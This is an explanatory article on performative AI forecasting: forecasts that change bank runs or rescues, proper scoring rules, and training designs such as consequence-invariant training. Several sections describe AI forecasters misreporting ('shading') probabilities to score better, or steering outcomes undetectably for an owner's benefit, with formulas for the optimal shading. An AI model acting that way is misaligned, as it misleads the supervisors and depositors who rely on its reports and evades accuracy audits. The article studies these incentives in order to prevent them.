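# AI forecasters whose predictions influence the decisions they forecast

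## What changes when a forecast guides the decision it is about

An AI forecaster is a system that gives probabilities for future events, such as a 30% chance that a certain bank fails this year. Most are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, with added software that runs the model through a long search of news and data before it produces a number. People want these forecasts to help them make decisions, and some of those decisions change the events being forecast. A forecast that affects the outcome it is about is called *performative*. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one. Machine-learning researchers have applied it to predictions since 2020, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026).

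A bank supervisor is a public authority that oversees banks and can force one to raise money, sell itself or close. Suppose it asks an AI forecaster how likely a bank is to fail this year, and the forecaster answers 30%. If the number leaks, depositors who had not planned to move their savings now do so, and a bank that might well have survived the year runs out of cash. If the supervisor instead keeps the number private and spends the next two weeks finding investors to put new capital into the bank, the bank survives and the 30% looks afterwards like a false alarm. If the supervisor had already decided what to do before asking and simply files the forecast, the bank's chances stay the same.

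Hospitals already use forecasts that can help cause or prevent the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Other models estimate the risk that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, and the patient stays home. Judged by these outcomes, the first model looks accurate and the second looks inaccurate, even though the second helped the patient.

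These cases differ in how the true probability responds to the announcement. The *reaction function* f gives the true probability f(p) of the event after people have read the forecast p. If announcing 30% sets off a rescue that cuts the risk to 5%, then f(30%) = 5%. For the answer that went into a file, f is flat because the risk is, say, 20% whatever the forecaster reports. A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point*, if it is still right after it is announced, so that f(p) = p. With the flat reaction function, the only self-consistent forecast is 20%, and the forecaster can ignore its audience.

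### Several right answers, or none

Once the audience reacts, there may be more than one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers who consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

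The second term vanishes when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is self-consistent. Other announcements miss by a few points:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the newspaper announces a probability between 10% and 60%, the true chance of a run is lower than announced, and if it announces one between 60% and 90%, the true chance is higher. If each edition printed the probability that the last one had produced, the forecast would drift from 50% down towards 10%, or from 70% up towards 90%. It would stay at 60% only if it started exactly there. So "how likely is a run?" has no single answer until somebody publishes a forecast. Two identical towns could have equally accurate newspapers, one printing 10% and the other 90%, and the second town would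 very probably lose its bank. Choosing which number to print requires a rule beyond accuracy, or a different question.

Whether a self-consistent forecast must exist is an older puzzle. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that public economic forecasting runs into an endless regress, because businesses react to the forecast, the forecaster allows for their reaction, they react to the corrected version, and so on. He compared it to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each choosing a railway station by guessing what the other has guessed. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), which opens with the story of a sound bank that becomes unable to pay because depositors hear a rumour that it can't and rush to withdraw their money.

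Two 1954 papers showed that a forecast can be correct even after people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in "The Predictability of Social Events", studied published price forecasts. Herbert Simon, in "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions", studied polls that voters read before voting. Both papers assumed that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the response jump. When the forecast is a single probability, an announcement of 0% cannot be too high and one of 100% cannot be too low, so with a continuous reaction, some announcement from 0% to 100% must match the true probability exactly. For events with more than two outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a general result about continuous functions. Oesterheld and colleagues add that there is only one such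 forecast if moving the announcement by a point always moves the true probability by less than some fixed fraction of a point.

Continuity is a real restriction, because officials like to use thresholds. Suppose the supervisor rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of failure is 20% or more and otherwise does nothing. The bank has a 40% chance of failing without a rescue and a 5% chance with one. Any forecast below 20% therefore leads to a 40% chance of failure, and any forecast of 20% or more leads to a 5% chance, so no forecast can be accurate.

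The supervisor can fix this by replacing the sharp threshold with a probability of rescue that rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 15% to certainty at 25%. A forecast of about 20.6% is then self-consistent, because it leads to a rescue about 56% of the time, which leaves the bank with a 20.6% chance of failing. But few supervisors would want to justify to parliament a rescue decided at random. The 1954 theorems also show only that a correct public forecast exists. The forecaster must still know the reaction function well enough to find that forecast, and must have some reason to announce it.

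### How accurate AI forecasters are, and who acts on them

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower loss is better. A forecaster that gave the bank a 30% chance of failing loses 0.49 if the bank fails and 0.09 if it survives. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average losses over 16 US Senate races of 0.086 for "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy, and 0.101 for prices on the betting site Polymarket. Both figures count Alaska, which was then undecided, as a Democratic win. Good Judgment, which published the comparison, sells superforecasters' forecasts.

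AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, at least on ordinary questions. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores from ForecastBench, an ongoing test on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. A score of 100 means perfect confidence and no mistakes, while a forecaster that answers 50% to everything gets 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier loss of about 0.097 per question, which is still far from perfect.

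The comparison is less reliable than its precise scores imply. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, the AI systems are answering different ones now, and a statistical adjustment is meant to correct for differences in difficulty. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and did little updating, and that AI systems may only be repeating the betting-market prices that accompany some of the questions. Good Judgment has a business to protect, but other evidence supports its second objection. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, tested ForecastBench's entrants against those prices and found 442 that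 did worse than the price and none that clearly beat it. When a supervisor asks an AI about a small bank, there may be no market price for it to copy.

More recent comparisons suggest that AI systems and human forecasters are roughly equal. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly tests its professional forecasters against AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that in the latest round ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead that luck could easily explain. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places.

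These results don't show how well AI systems answer the supervisor's main question, which is how likely the bank is to fail *if* the supervisor steps in and how likely if it does not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when researchers tried them about a year earlier. The specialists Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. The benchmarks also don't test a forecaster whose answers change the result. For example, one ForecastBench question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and a forecast could not have affected the temperature.

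People already act on AI forecasts. In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026), founders of forecasting companies say that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Clients of one company, Mantic, use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic has also worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for the regulation of its industry. The investment firm Bridgewater has built its own forecaster, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe in the technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Other forecasts are open to anyone. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities from three AI companies alongside those of human experts. Much of the evidence on customers comes from people who sell forecasts, and none of the customers it describes is a bank supervisor.

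Price may matter as much as accuracy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports paying $8 for a forecast of whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and gave a probability of 7%, while a rival company's system gave 8.8%. At that price, a bank supervisor could buy a forecast every morning for each bank it oversees. Larger depositors could do the same, and if the systems tend to agree, supervisors and depositors would all be reacting to nearly the same forecast.

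### Honest influence, shading and steering

A forecaster is not at fault merely for influencing the outcome. If the newspaper prints a 10% chance of a bank run and the chance settles at 10% after depositors react, the forecast has affected what depositors do and is still accurate. This is called *honest influence*, and a supervisor could avoid it only if they stopped reading forecasts.

*Shading* is reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster expects to hold once the report has been read. Accuracy scores are supposed to prevent it. The Brier loss, for example, is a *proper scoring rule*, a score under which honest reporting is best as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. A forecaster that believes the risk is 30% expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.25 if it reports either 10% or 50%. But that calculation assumes the risk stays at 30% whatever the forecaster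 reports. In the bank-run example, the risk depends on the report. Reporting 5% instead of 10% calms depositors a little more, which lowers the true chance of a run to 8.5%. The expected loss drops from 0.090 to 0.079 because a less likely run is easier to predict, so the forecaster scores better by reporting a number it knows to be wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which any dishonest report does worse when reports have no influence, rewards shading under some reaction functions. The amount of shading depends on the score and on how strongly people react.

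*Steering* is choosing a report for the outcome or decision it will bring about, whether or not the report comes true. It can overlap with shading. A forecaster whose owner holds shares in the bank might steer by shading, reporting 35% to the supervisor who uses a threshold, knowing that the rescue will cut the risk to 5%. Shading for a better score also involves some steering, since the score improves only because depositors stay calmer. A forecaster can also shade without steering, for example by habitually adding five points to every risk to sound careful. And when the supervisor's threshold leaves no self-consistent forecast, even a forecaster with no motive has to report a number it expects to be wrong.

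Steering is harder to detect when the forecaster does not shade its forecasts. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate once published, and both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. A forecaster whose owner had bet against the bank could publish 90% every time. A run would follow nine times in ten, as forecast, and an auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

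## Finding out whether the forecaster gains by shading

An accuracy score rewards shading only under certain conditions, and an operator can check most of them before relying on a single forecast. There are four questions to ask:

1. Does anyone act on the forecast?
2. Does the action change the outcome that decides the forecaster's score?
3. Does the process that trains or selects the forecaster respond to that change?
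4. Can the forecaster predict how people will react to its report?

The supervisor has to trace who receives a forecast, including anyone who might get it through a leak, to find out whether anyone acts on it. Whether the action affects the score depends partly on how the question is worded. If the question is whether the bank fails this year, a rescue in March changes the answer, but a high forecast that only moves the bank up the list for an inspection next spring does not.

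If nobody acts on the forecast, or if the action doesn't affect the scored outcome, the Brier loss rewards honest reporting and the operator doesn't need to check further. Otherwise the forecaster can almost always gain by shading its report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

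A forecaster that could gain by shading its forecasts won't necessarily do so. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's results. He can forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. This improves his score because he can affect the match and someone scores his forecast afterwards. If he were tested only on past World Cups, playing badly would not improve his score.

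### How a change in training can activate an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. If a supervisor rescues banks because of forecasts, an incentive to shade is present. The training method determines whether it is revealed, and a forecaster that cannot work out how depositors will react may still not pursue it.

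Their experiments used very small learning programs. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. Whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step, which makes it trivial to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

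In another test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the program to count only the current round's points, so it should defect every time.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests and almost never accepted a lower score now for a higher one later. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. It runs many copies of the learner side by side, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The scoring method did not change, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests, and frequent selection made failure more common. Learners that happened to cooperate had easier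 rounds later, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them.

Looking further ahead was only part of the explanation. Some learners failed even when the outer loop selected after every step, too soon for a sacrifice in one round to bring a reward in the next. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is already receiving the benefit. To check this, they ran a different algorithm with no outer loop, which also counted only the current round's reward but tended to repeat its moves. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. So an operator can't rule out the problem just by setting the training algorithm to ignore future rewards.

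In another simulation, a news service recommended articles and learned from clicks. When an outer loop selected among 20 learners every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, selection produced extra change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, so only the more capable learners exploited their influence.

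Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two small tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It did not work well in the news simulation.

These results are six years old, and the learners were far simpler than any language model. In the game, a single number determined the program's whole strategy. The researchers had also built the opportunity to cheat into every environment. One finding still carries over, which is that a learner can behave as intended until somebody adds a selection step, and then behave differently while being scored in exactly the same way.

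As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have shown a language model shading its forecasts because their effects improved its score. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, produced this behaviour in a small neural network that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. The network became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose and less accurate about the eight actions overall, because it pushed the choice towards actions with predictable results. But Hudson had built the decision maker's reaction directly into the calculation that adjusted the network, so the network, unlike ordinary forecasting systems, received an explicit signal about how to exploit that reaction.

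### Training on past questions, live questions and track records

Most published AI forecasters learn from questions that have already resolved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They used the negative Brier loss as the reward. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used the same kind of reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket. They let the model search the web but filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. Mantic, the company whose clients trade on its forecasts, has trained a model on about 10,000 past questions.

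In all these cases the event was over before the model answered, so the forecast could not affect it. For example, reporting a 5% chance of a past bank run instead of 10% cannot change what depositors did. Training on past questions therefore rewards honest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its own training method gives the highest reward when the model reports the probability that its dated sources support.

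Past questions have a different weakness, since the model may already have read the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) therefore recommends testing forecasters on questions that were still open during training. This is good advice, but it can bring back the incentive to shade if people see the test forecasts and act on them. An operator can avoid this by sealing the forecasts until the questions resolve.

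Training on live questions is newer. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects 500 questions every evening, asks a model for probabilities, looks up the answers the next evening and updates the model. Over eight days, three small open models became more accurate and better calibrated. Because the outcomes come after the forecasts, this method could in principle reward a model for influencing them. It probably didn't here, because the system stores the forecasts, the paper doesn't mention publishing them, and a typical question is about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which a forecast can't affect.

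If an operator did publish such forecasts, whether the model learned to shade would depend heavily on the details of the training algorithm. Han and colleagues' models answer each question four times, and training rewards each answer according to how it compares with the other three. Suppose that, for the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, three of the answers are 10%, one is 5%, and the newspaper publishes the 5%. The true chance of a run falls to 8.5%, which improves the expected score of all four answers. But the 10% answers now have an expected loss of 0.078, compared with 0.079 for the published answer, so training favours 10%. An algorithm that compared each published forecast's loss with last month's average would instead credit the 5% forecast with the whole improvement, and so would teach the model to shade.

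An operator can also bring the incentive back after training by choosing between forecasters on their live records. Suppose two vendors serve similar towns. One announces a 10% chance of a run and has an expected loss of 0.090. The other announces 5%, perhaps because its engineers dislike alarming people, and has an expected loss of 0.079. A customer that hires whichever vendor has the better record will tend to hire the one that shades. Neither forecaster needs to understand depositors, because the customer selects between them by their results, as population-based training selected between models in the 2020 experiments. The same thing can happen when a developer saves several versions of a model during training (*checkpoints*) and keeps the one whose published forecasts scored best.

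Luck would often hide a difference this small. If outcomes are independent, each vendor would need about 4,000 forecasts before the expected gap reached twice its standard error. A supervisor with a few dozen banks will never have that many, but a vendor that pools results from all its customers might. It is safer to compare vendors on forecasts of the same banks, scored against the same outcomes, because a vendor that calms depositors then makes its rival's forecasts easier too.

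### Retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts changed

Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast in many similar towns, and each month retrains its forecaster on what happened after the previous forecast. The forecast then drifts towards 10% or 90%, as it did when each edition printed the probability that the previous edition had produced. The earlier forecasts affected the outcomes in the data, but those outcomes are fixed by the time of retraining, so the forecaster can improve its score only by matching them.

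The reason is visible in the formula for the Brier loss. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, its expected loss is

L(p, q) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. The term q(1 − q) is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would incur because the event is uncertain. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Retraining holds q at its recorded value, so the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and the best report is p = q.

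The process settles at a forecast p\* that is the best response to the outcomes it produces, meaning that p = p\* minimises L(p, f(p\*)). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a forecast *performatively stable*. Under the Brier loss, it must satisfy p\* = f(p\*), so it is self-consistent. A *performatively optimal* forecast instead minimises L(p, f(p)), where the true probability changes with the report, so the forecaster can lower its loss by making the event more predictable.

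For the newspaper, the two standards give very different answers:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | better score than 10%, but inaccurate |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | stable |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | stable, but retraining moves away from it |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | stable |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | optimal |

Forecasting a 100% chance of a run gives the best expected score. This overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points, but it also makes a run so likely that little uncertainty remains to lower the score. If the newspaper announced 100%, retraining would lower next month's forecast to 94.6%, and later forecasts would gradually fall towards 90%.

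The starting forecast alone determines whether retraining ends at 10% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could make such a forecaster safer, because its predictions are honest and it does not choose among the self-consistent ones to serve a goal. But the result can still be harmful, since a newspaper whose first forecast happened to be 65% would end up at 90%, and most towns where people read it would suffer a run.

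Many machine-learning researchers prefer the optimal solution to the stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the field's aim as finding models that perform well on the data those models bring about. Stable solutions can be far from the best by that standard, so Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed methods for minimising the loss directly. That makes sense for a lender that wants fewer bad loans and doesn't mind how its model achieves this. But a supervisor who wants to know how likely a bank is to fail should prefer the stable forecast, despite its worse score.

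Retraining does not always produce a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches a single stable solution if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. A sharp threshold violates the second condition. Suppose the supervisor rescues every bank with a forecast risk of 20% or more, as in the earlier example. After a forecast of 40%, the supervisor rescues the banks, only 5% fail, and retraining lowers the forecast to 5%. The supervisor then rescues none of them, 40% fail, and retraining raises the forecast to 40% again. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting when predictions change outcomes, mentions a related problem in medicine, where updating a model on patients whose outcomes it affected can make it worse.

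The protection against shading also depends on using the new outcomes only as data. If the newspaper keeps whichever month's forecaster had the lowest live loss, it is again selecting forecasters for their influence on the outcomes.

### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this separation a rule. Its design, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed set of data. The Predictor's training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities obtained by using Bayes' rule to update some initial assumptions with the data.

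Under *consequence-invariant training*, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when they release its answers. The rule covers the training objective, how each update works and the choice of checkpoint, so it excludes reinforcement learning on the results of published forecasts and picking a checkpoint by its live record.

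Developers may still train the Predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own forecasts. They may also add outcomes to the data for a later training run, as long as those outcomes are included as ordinary observations. For example, the bank supervisor could tell next year's forecaster which banks failed this year, but could not keep this year's forecaster as a reward for its good results.

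Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images that the initial assumptions treat as equally likely, training must not favour a Predictor for bringing about one rather than the other. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the number to +10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and no check of its accuracy would reveal this.

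A Predictor that respects the symmetry cannot do that. It must give a downward move at −3 the same chance it gives an upward move at +3, so any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that outsiders would find it hard to verify the symmetry by testing a finished system.

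### What the safety bound assumes

Following the rule removes the reward for influence, but training might still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance of this. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, even after a filter has withheld the answers that the Predictor itself rates as risky. They then prove that

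chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the result is reassuring only if R and C are both small. For R, the paper argues that serious harm would require many errors that all point the same way. In its example, a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, since real errors are not independent. For C, it argues that there is no particular reason to expect training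 to find the dangerous Predictors when nothing rewards the harm.

Researchers cannot calculate either number directly in practice. They could refute the claim about R by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training results, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The argument also fits the bank supervisor's problem poorly, because it concerns harms that need a long series of coordinated mistakes, whereas one wrong forecast could lead a supervisor to close a sound bank. Shading can also be as simple as taking five percentage points off every risk estimate, which would add only 0.0025 to the forecaster's Brier loss on past questions. The rule about training is useful to the supervisor whether or not the bound holds.

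Current forecasters would not meet the full specification. Bengio and colleagues do not build their Predictor from an existing language model, because they think such models learn human drives from human text and learn to please people from later training. AI forecasters are normally built from existing models, and Afifi and colleagues started from one in the Qwen family. An operator can apply the rule to the forecasting stage of training, but the forecaster still inherits whatever the model learned earlier.

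### Whether a model trained on history would stay honest

The main objection to relying on past data is that it cannot distinguish a forecaster that reports what it expects from one that reports whatever will score best. The two give identical answers on resolved questions, because no report can change the outcome. They differ only after the supervisor or the depositors start listening to the forecasts. In the bank-run example, the honest forecaster would then announce one of the self-consistent probabilities, while the score-seeking one would call a run certain. Hudson lists this as one of the main ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence without being trained to.

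The 2020 experiments do not settle whether a language model would ignore incentives that its training had not revealed. The ordinary learners in those experiments did ignore them, but they had no way of working out that the incentives existed. A language model has read about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies. If it can search the web, it may also find news reports of how people reacted to its earlier forecasts.

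Bengio and colleagues reply first that a perfectly trained Predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, which follows from the data and has no goals. Their training includes questions about what would happen if the Predictor released a given answer, so matching the posterior means answering those honestly too. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the data. This would teach the Predictor about its influence without rewarding it for using it. But it would also give a Predictor that had become score-seeking the knowledge it needs to shade well, so the defence depends on such Predictors being rare.

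For a Predictor that is not perfectly trained, they rely on the argument behind the bound. A hidden goal would have to produce a consistent pattern of errors, and nothing in training would favour that pattern. How convincing this is depends on how common score-seeking is among models that forecast the past well. It may be rare, since honest forecasting is enough to do well on past questions and doesn't require a model of the audience. But "get a good score" is also a simple rule, and reinforcement learning on Brier losses might teach it directly. The comparison with 10,000 separate coincidences would then be misleading, because a single learned goal could produce all the errors.

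The Predictor must reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability. If it were choosing a forecast for its effects, signs of this should appear in those statements, where an auditor could find them. However, a network might hold beliefs that it never puts into words, and this part of the problem remains open.

Hudson's network provides some indirect evidence. Once the network had learned to push the decision maker towards predictable actions, Hudson removed the decision maker's reaction from the training calculation, which made the training resemble learning from historical data. The network then exploited its influence less, although it improved more slowly and by a smaller amount than under a method in which two forecasts competed. So training with outcomes held fixed can at least weaken this behaviour in a small network. Nobody has yet run the corresponding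 test on a language model, which is to train it only on past questions and then check whether its forecasts change once it learns that people will act on them.

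## Working out how far an accuracy score pulls a forecast from the truth

How far a score-seeking forecaster would shade depends mostly on how strongly its announcement moves the outcome. The calculation is simplest when the reaction function is a straight line:

f(p) = s + a(p − s).

Here s is the self-consistent forecast and a is the *strength of influence*. If a is 0.2, announcing a risk ten points higher raises the true risk by two points. If a is zero, nobody reacts to the forecast. If a is negative, announcing a higher risk lowers the true risk, as when a supervisor rescues the banks that look weakest.

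Putting f(p) in place of q in the formula for the Brier loss gives

L = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

When a forecaster announces s, the first term, the penalty for inaccuracy, is zero. If it moves the announcement slightly away from s, that term grows only with the square of the step, while the second term, the loss from uncertainty, changes in direct proportion to the step. A small step in the right direction therefore lowers the total, unless a is zero or s is exactly 50%.

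To find where the forecaster should stop, multiply out the loss, which becomes p² − 2p f(p) + f(p), and set its slope to zero. The slope is 2p − 2f(p) − 2ap + a, so at the best report

p − f(p) = a(p − 0.5).

The left-hand side is the forecaster's error. It grows with the strength of influence and with the distance of the report from 50%. Solving for p gives, when a is below 1/2,

p = (2(1 − a)s − a) / (2(1 − 2a)).

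If the answer falls below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0% or 100%, respectively. Chan (2022) derives an equivalent formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

For a bank with a self-consistent risk of 30% and a = 0.2, the report with the lowest expected loss is 23.3%, and the true risk after that announcement is 28.7%. The error of 5.3 points adds 0.0028 to the expected loss, but the lower risk reduces the loss from uncertainty by 0.0055. The total is 0.207, compared with 0.210 for a report of 30%.

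That is a small reward for a fairly large error. A customer comparing an honest vendor with one that shades this much would need about 50,000 independent forecasts from each before the expected gap in their scores reached twice its standard error. Selection on live records would rarely pick out such mild shading, but a forecaster that understood the reaction function could calculate the best-scoring report directly.

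### Strong influence and rare events

The results for the same bank vary greatly with the strength of influence. An honest report of 30% has an expected loss of 0.210 in every row.

| Strength of influence a | Best-scoring report | True risk afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 34.4% | 28.2% | 0.206 |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 0.201 |
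| 0.4 | 0% | 18% | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 12% | 0.120 |

When a is above 1/2, the loss curve bends the other way, and the report where its slope is zero is the worst one instead of the best. The best report is then either 0% or 100%. With a at 0.6, the formula gives 90%, which has an expected loss of 0.282. Announcing 0% leads to a true risk of 12% and an expected loss of 0.12, while announcing 100% leads to a true risk of 72% and an expected loss of 0.28.

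An accuracy score pulls a forecast towards certainty because nearly certain events are easy to predict. If a bank has a 30% risk of failure, the easiest way to make the outcome more certain is to make failure less likely, since the risk is already below 50%. For a bank with a 70% risk, the same score would reward exaggerating the danger.

When an event is rare, far less influence is enough to produce a report of 0%. The formula gives zero whenever s is at most a/(2(1 − a)), which is 12.5% when a is 0.2. A sound bank with a 1% risk and a shaky one with a 12% risk would both get a report of 0%, so the supervisor could not tell which to inspect first.

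Above that cutoff, a supervisor who knew a could calculate the true risk from the reported risk p, because the true risk is (1 − a)p + a/2. A report of 23.3% would then mean a true risk of 28.7%. But if the forecaster were honest, this correction would introduce an error. And if depositors learned to apply it too, they would react to the announcement differently, so the supervisor would have to work out a again.

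### When people act against the forecast

The row with a negative a is closest to the case of a supervisor who uses the forecast privately to decide on rescues. Here the report that scores best overstates the risk, because exaggerating makes a rescue more likely, which lowers the true risk and makes survival easier to predict. The report moves towards 50% while the true risk moves away from it. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, prove that this reversal holds for straight-line reactions in general.

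Chan finds a similar reversal with a curved reaction, in which a very confident forecast pushes the true probability back towards 50%. For example, voters may stay at home if they hear their candidate is almost sure to win. To correct for shading, an operator therefore has to know whether people follow the forecast or act against it, since correcting in the wrong direction would double the error.

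The forecaster also needs this information, but it could get it by trial and error. Tsoy and colleagues simulated a learner that was told the reaction was a straight line but not its slope. The event had a 70% chance without any influence, and a was 0.15. After some exploratory forecasts, the learner settled close to the theoretical best report of 74.3%, at which the true chance is 70.6%. In one version it announced 0% or 100% at random for the first four rounds, which a supervisor would surely have noticed. The result shows that the reaction can be learned from experience, but the learner was a simple program built to minimise its loss after people had reacted, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would try to learn it.

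The size of the pull also depends on how quickly people react. If the forecaster updates every morning but depositors take a day to react, today's forecast cannot affect today's outcome. Tsoy and colleagues show that in this case a forecaster counting only today's score does best by being honest. A forecaster that also counts tomorrow's score should shade today's forecast to make tomorrow's outcome easier to predict.

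### Choosing a different scoring rule

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy's early paper on scoring rules (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Without that assumption, shading is possible under every strictly proper score, but some scores produce much smaller errors than others.

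Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard description of scoring rules to show why. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster that announces p and is right, let g(p) be the slope of G, and let g′(p) be the slope of g. For a yes-or-no question, any best report strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where f′(p) is the local strength of influence. A self-consistent report makes the left-hand side zero, so it can be the best report only if people do not react at all near that point or if g happens to be zero there. For the Brier loss, g is zero only at 50%. This is why the best report is almost never self-consistent, even when the reaction is weak and there is only one self-consistent forecast.

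The formula also limits the error. Under the Brier loss, g/g′ equals p − 0.5, so if the strength of influence never exceeds a in either direction, then

|p − f(p)| ≤ a/2.

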